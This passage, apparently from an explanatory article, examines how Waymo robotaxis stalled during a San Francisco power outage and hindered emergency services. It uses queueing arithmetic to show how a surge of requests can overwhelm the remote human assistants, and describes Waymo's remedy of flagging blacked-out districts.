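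A stop can do harm even if the car later drives on. Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cases where emergency workers had moved its cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that at least three Waymo vehicles had hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut.

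Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Sam Cooper of Waymo conceded to the city's supervisors that "we did not perform well in that regard".

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The cars did mostly recognise the dark signals and respond cautiously, but they were also designed to wait for a person, which depended on a person being free. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University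 argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

### When many vehicles ask at once

For a single car, asking a person is an excellent fallback, because someone is nearly always free. For a fleet, it depends on the cars needing help at different times. Let N cars each send λ requests an hour, and let c assistants each take s hours per answer. The backlog grows whenever

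Nλ > c/s.

If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, at unrelated times, about 50 requests arrive each minute. Waymo's 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute if each answer takes 30 seconds.

In a power cut, cars can't be assumed to request help at unrelated moments. If all 829 cars in the affected area asked at once, the same 70 people would answer 280 of them in the first two minutes and the last after about six. After two minutes, the other 549 would have stood still long enough to risk counting as stoppages. A car stopped at a junction also holds up the cars behind it, including robotaxis that may then send their own requests.

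The published figures don't fully explain what happened that evening. Waymo's cars crossed just over 7,000 dark signals that day. If they had asked for confirmation every time, they would have sent an average of about 640 requests an hour over the eleven hours. A team of 70 people who take 30 seconds per request can answer 8,400 an hour. The team would fall behind only if each answer took more than about six and a half minutes at that average rate, or about 80 seconds at a peak of five times the average. Fewer assistants may have been on duty in December than in February, and they also had to serve other cities. Many requests may have concerned blocked lanes or police officers directing traffic, not the signals themselves. Neither of Waymo's accounts of the outage gives the number of requests or the time each one took.

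More staff would raise the limit, but paying hundreds of people to wait for a rare emergency is expensive, and they can't help a car they can't reach. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that this outage also took down mobile networks. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that a vehicle that loses contact will often seek a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. This is sensible for one car, but after an earthquake, hundreds of cars pulling over at once could block the streets that ambulances need.

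Waymo's remedy is to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. An alert now sounds when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, and Waymo can mark a whole district as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations before they cross. This uses information that no single car has, namely that nearby cars face the same problem. It also makes the cars rely more on their own reading of a junction, with less human checking, on a night when the streets are dark and police officers may be directing traffic by hand.
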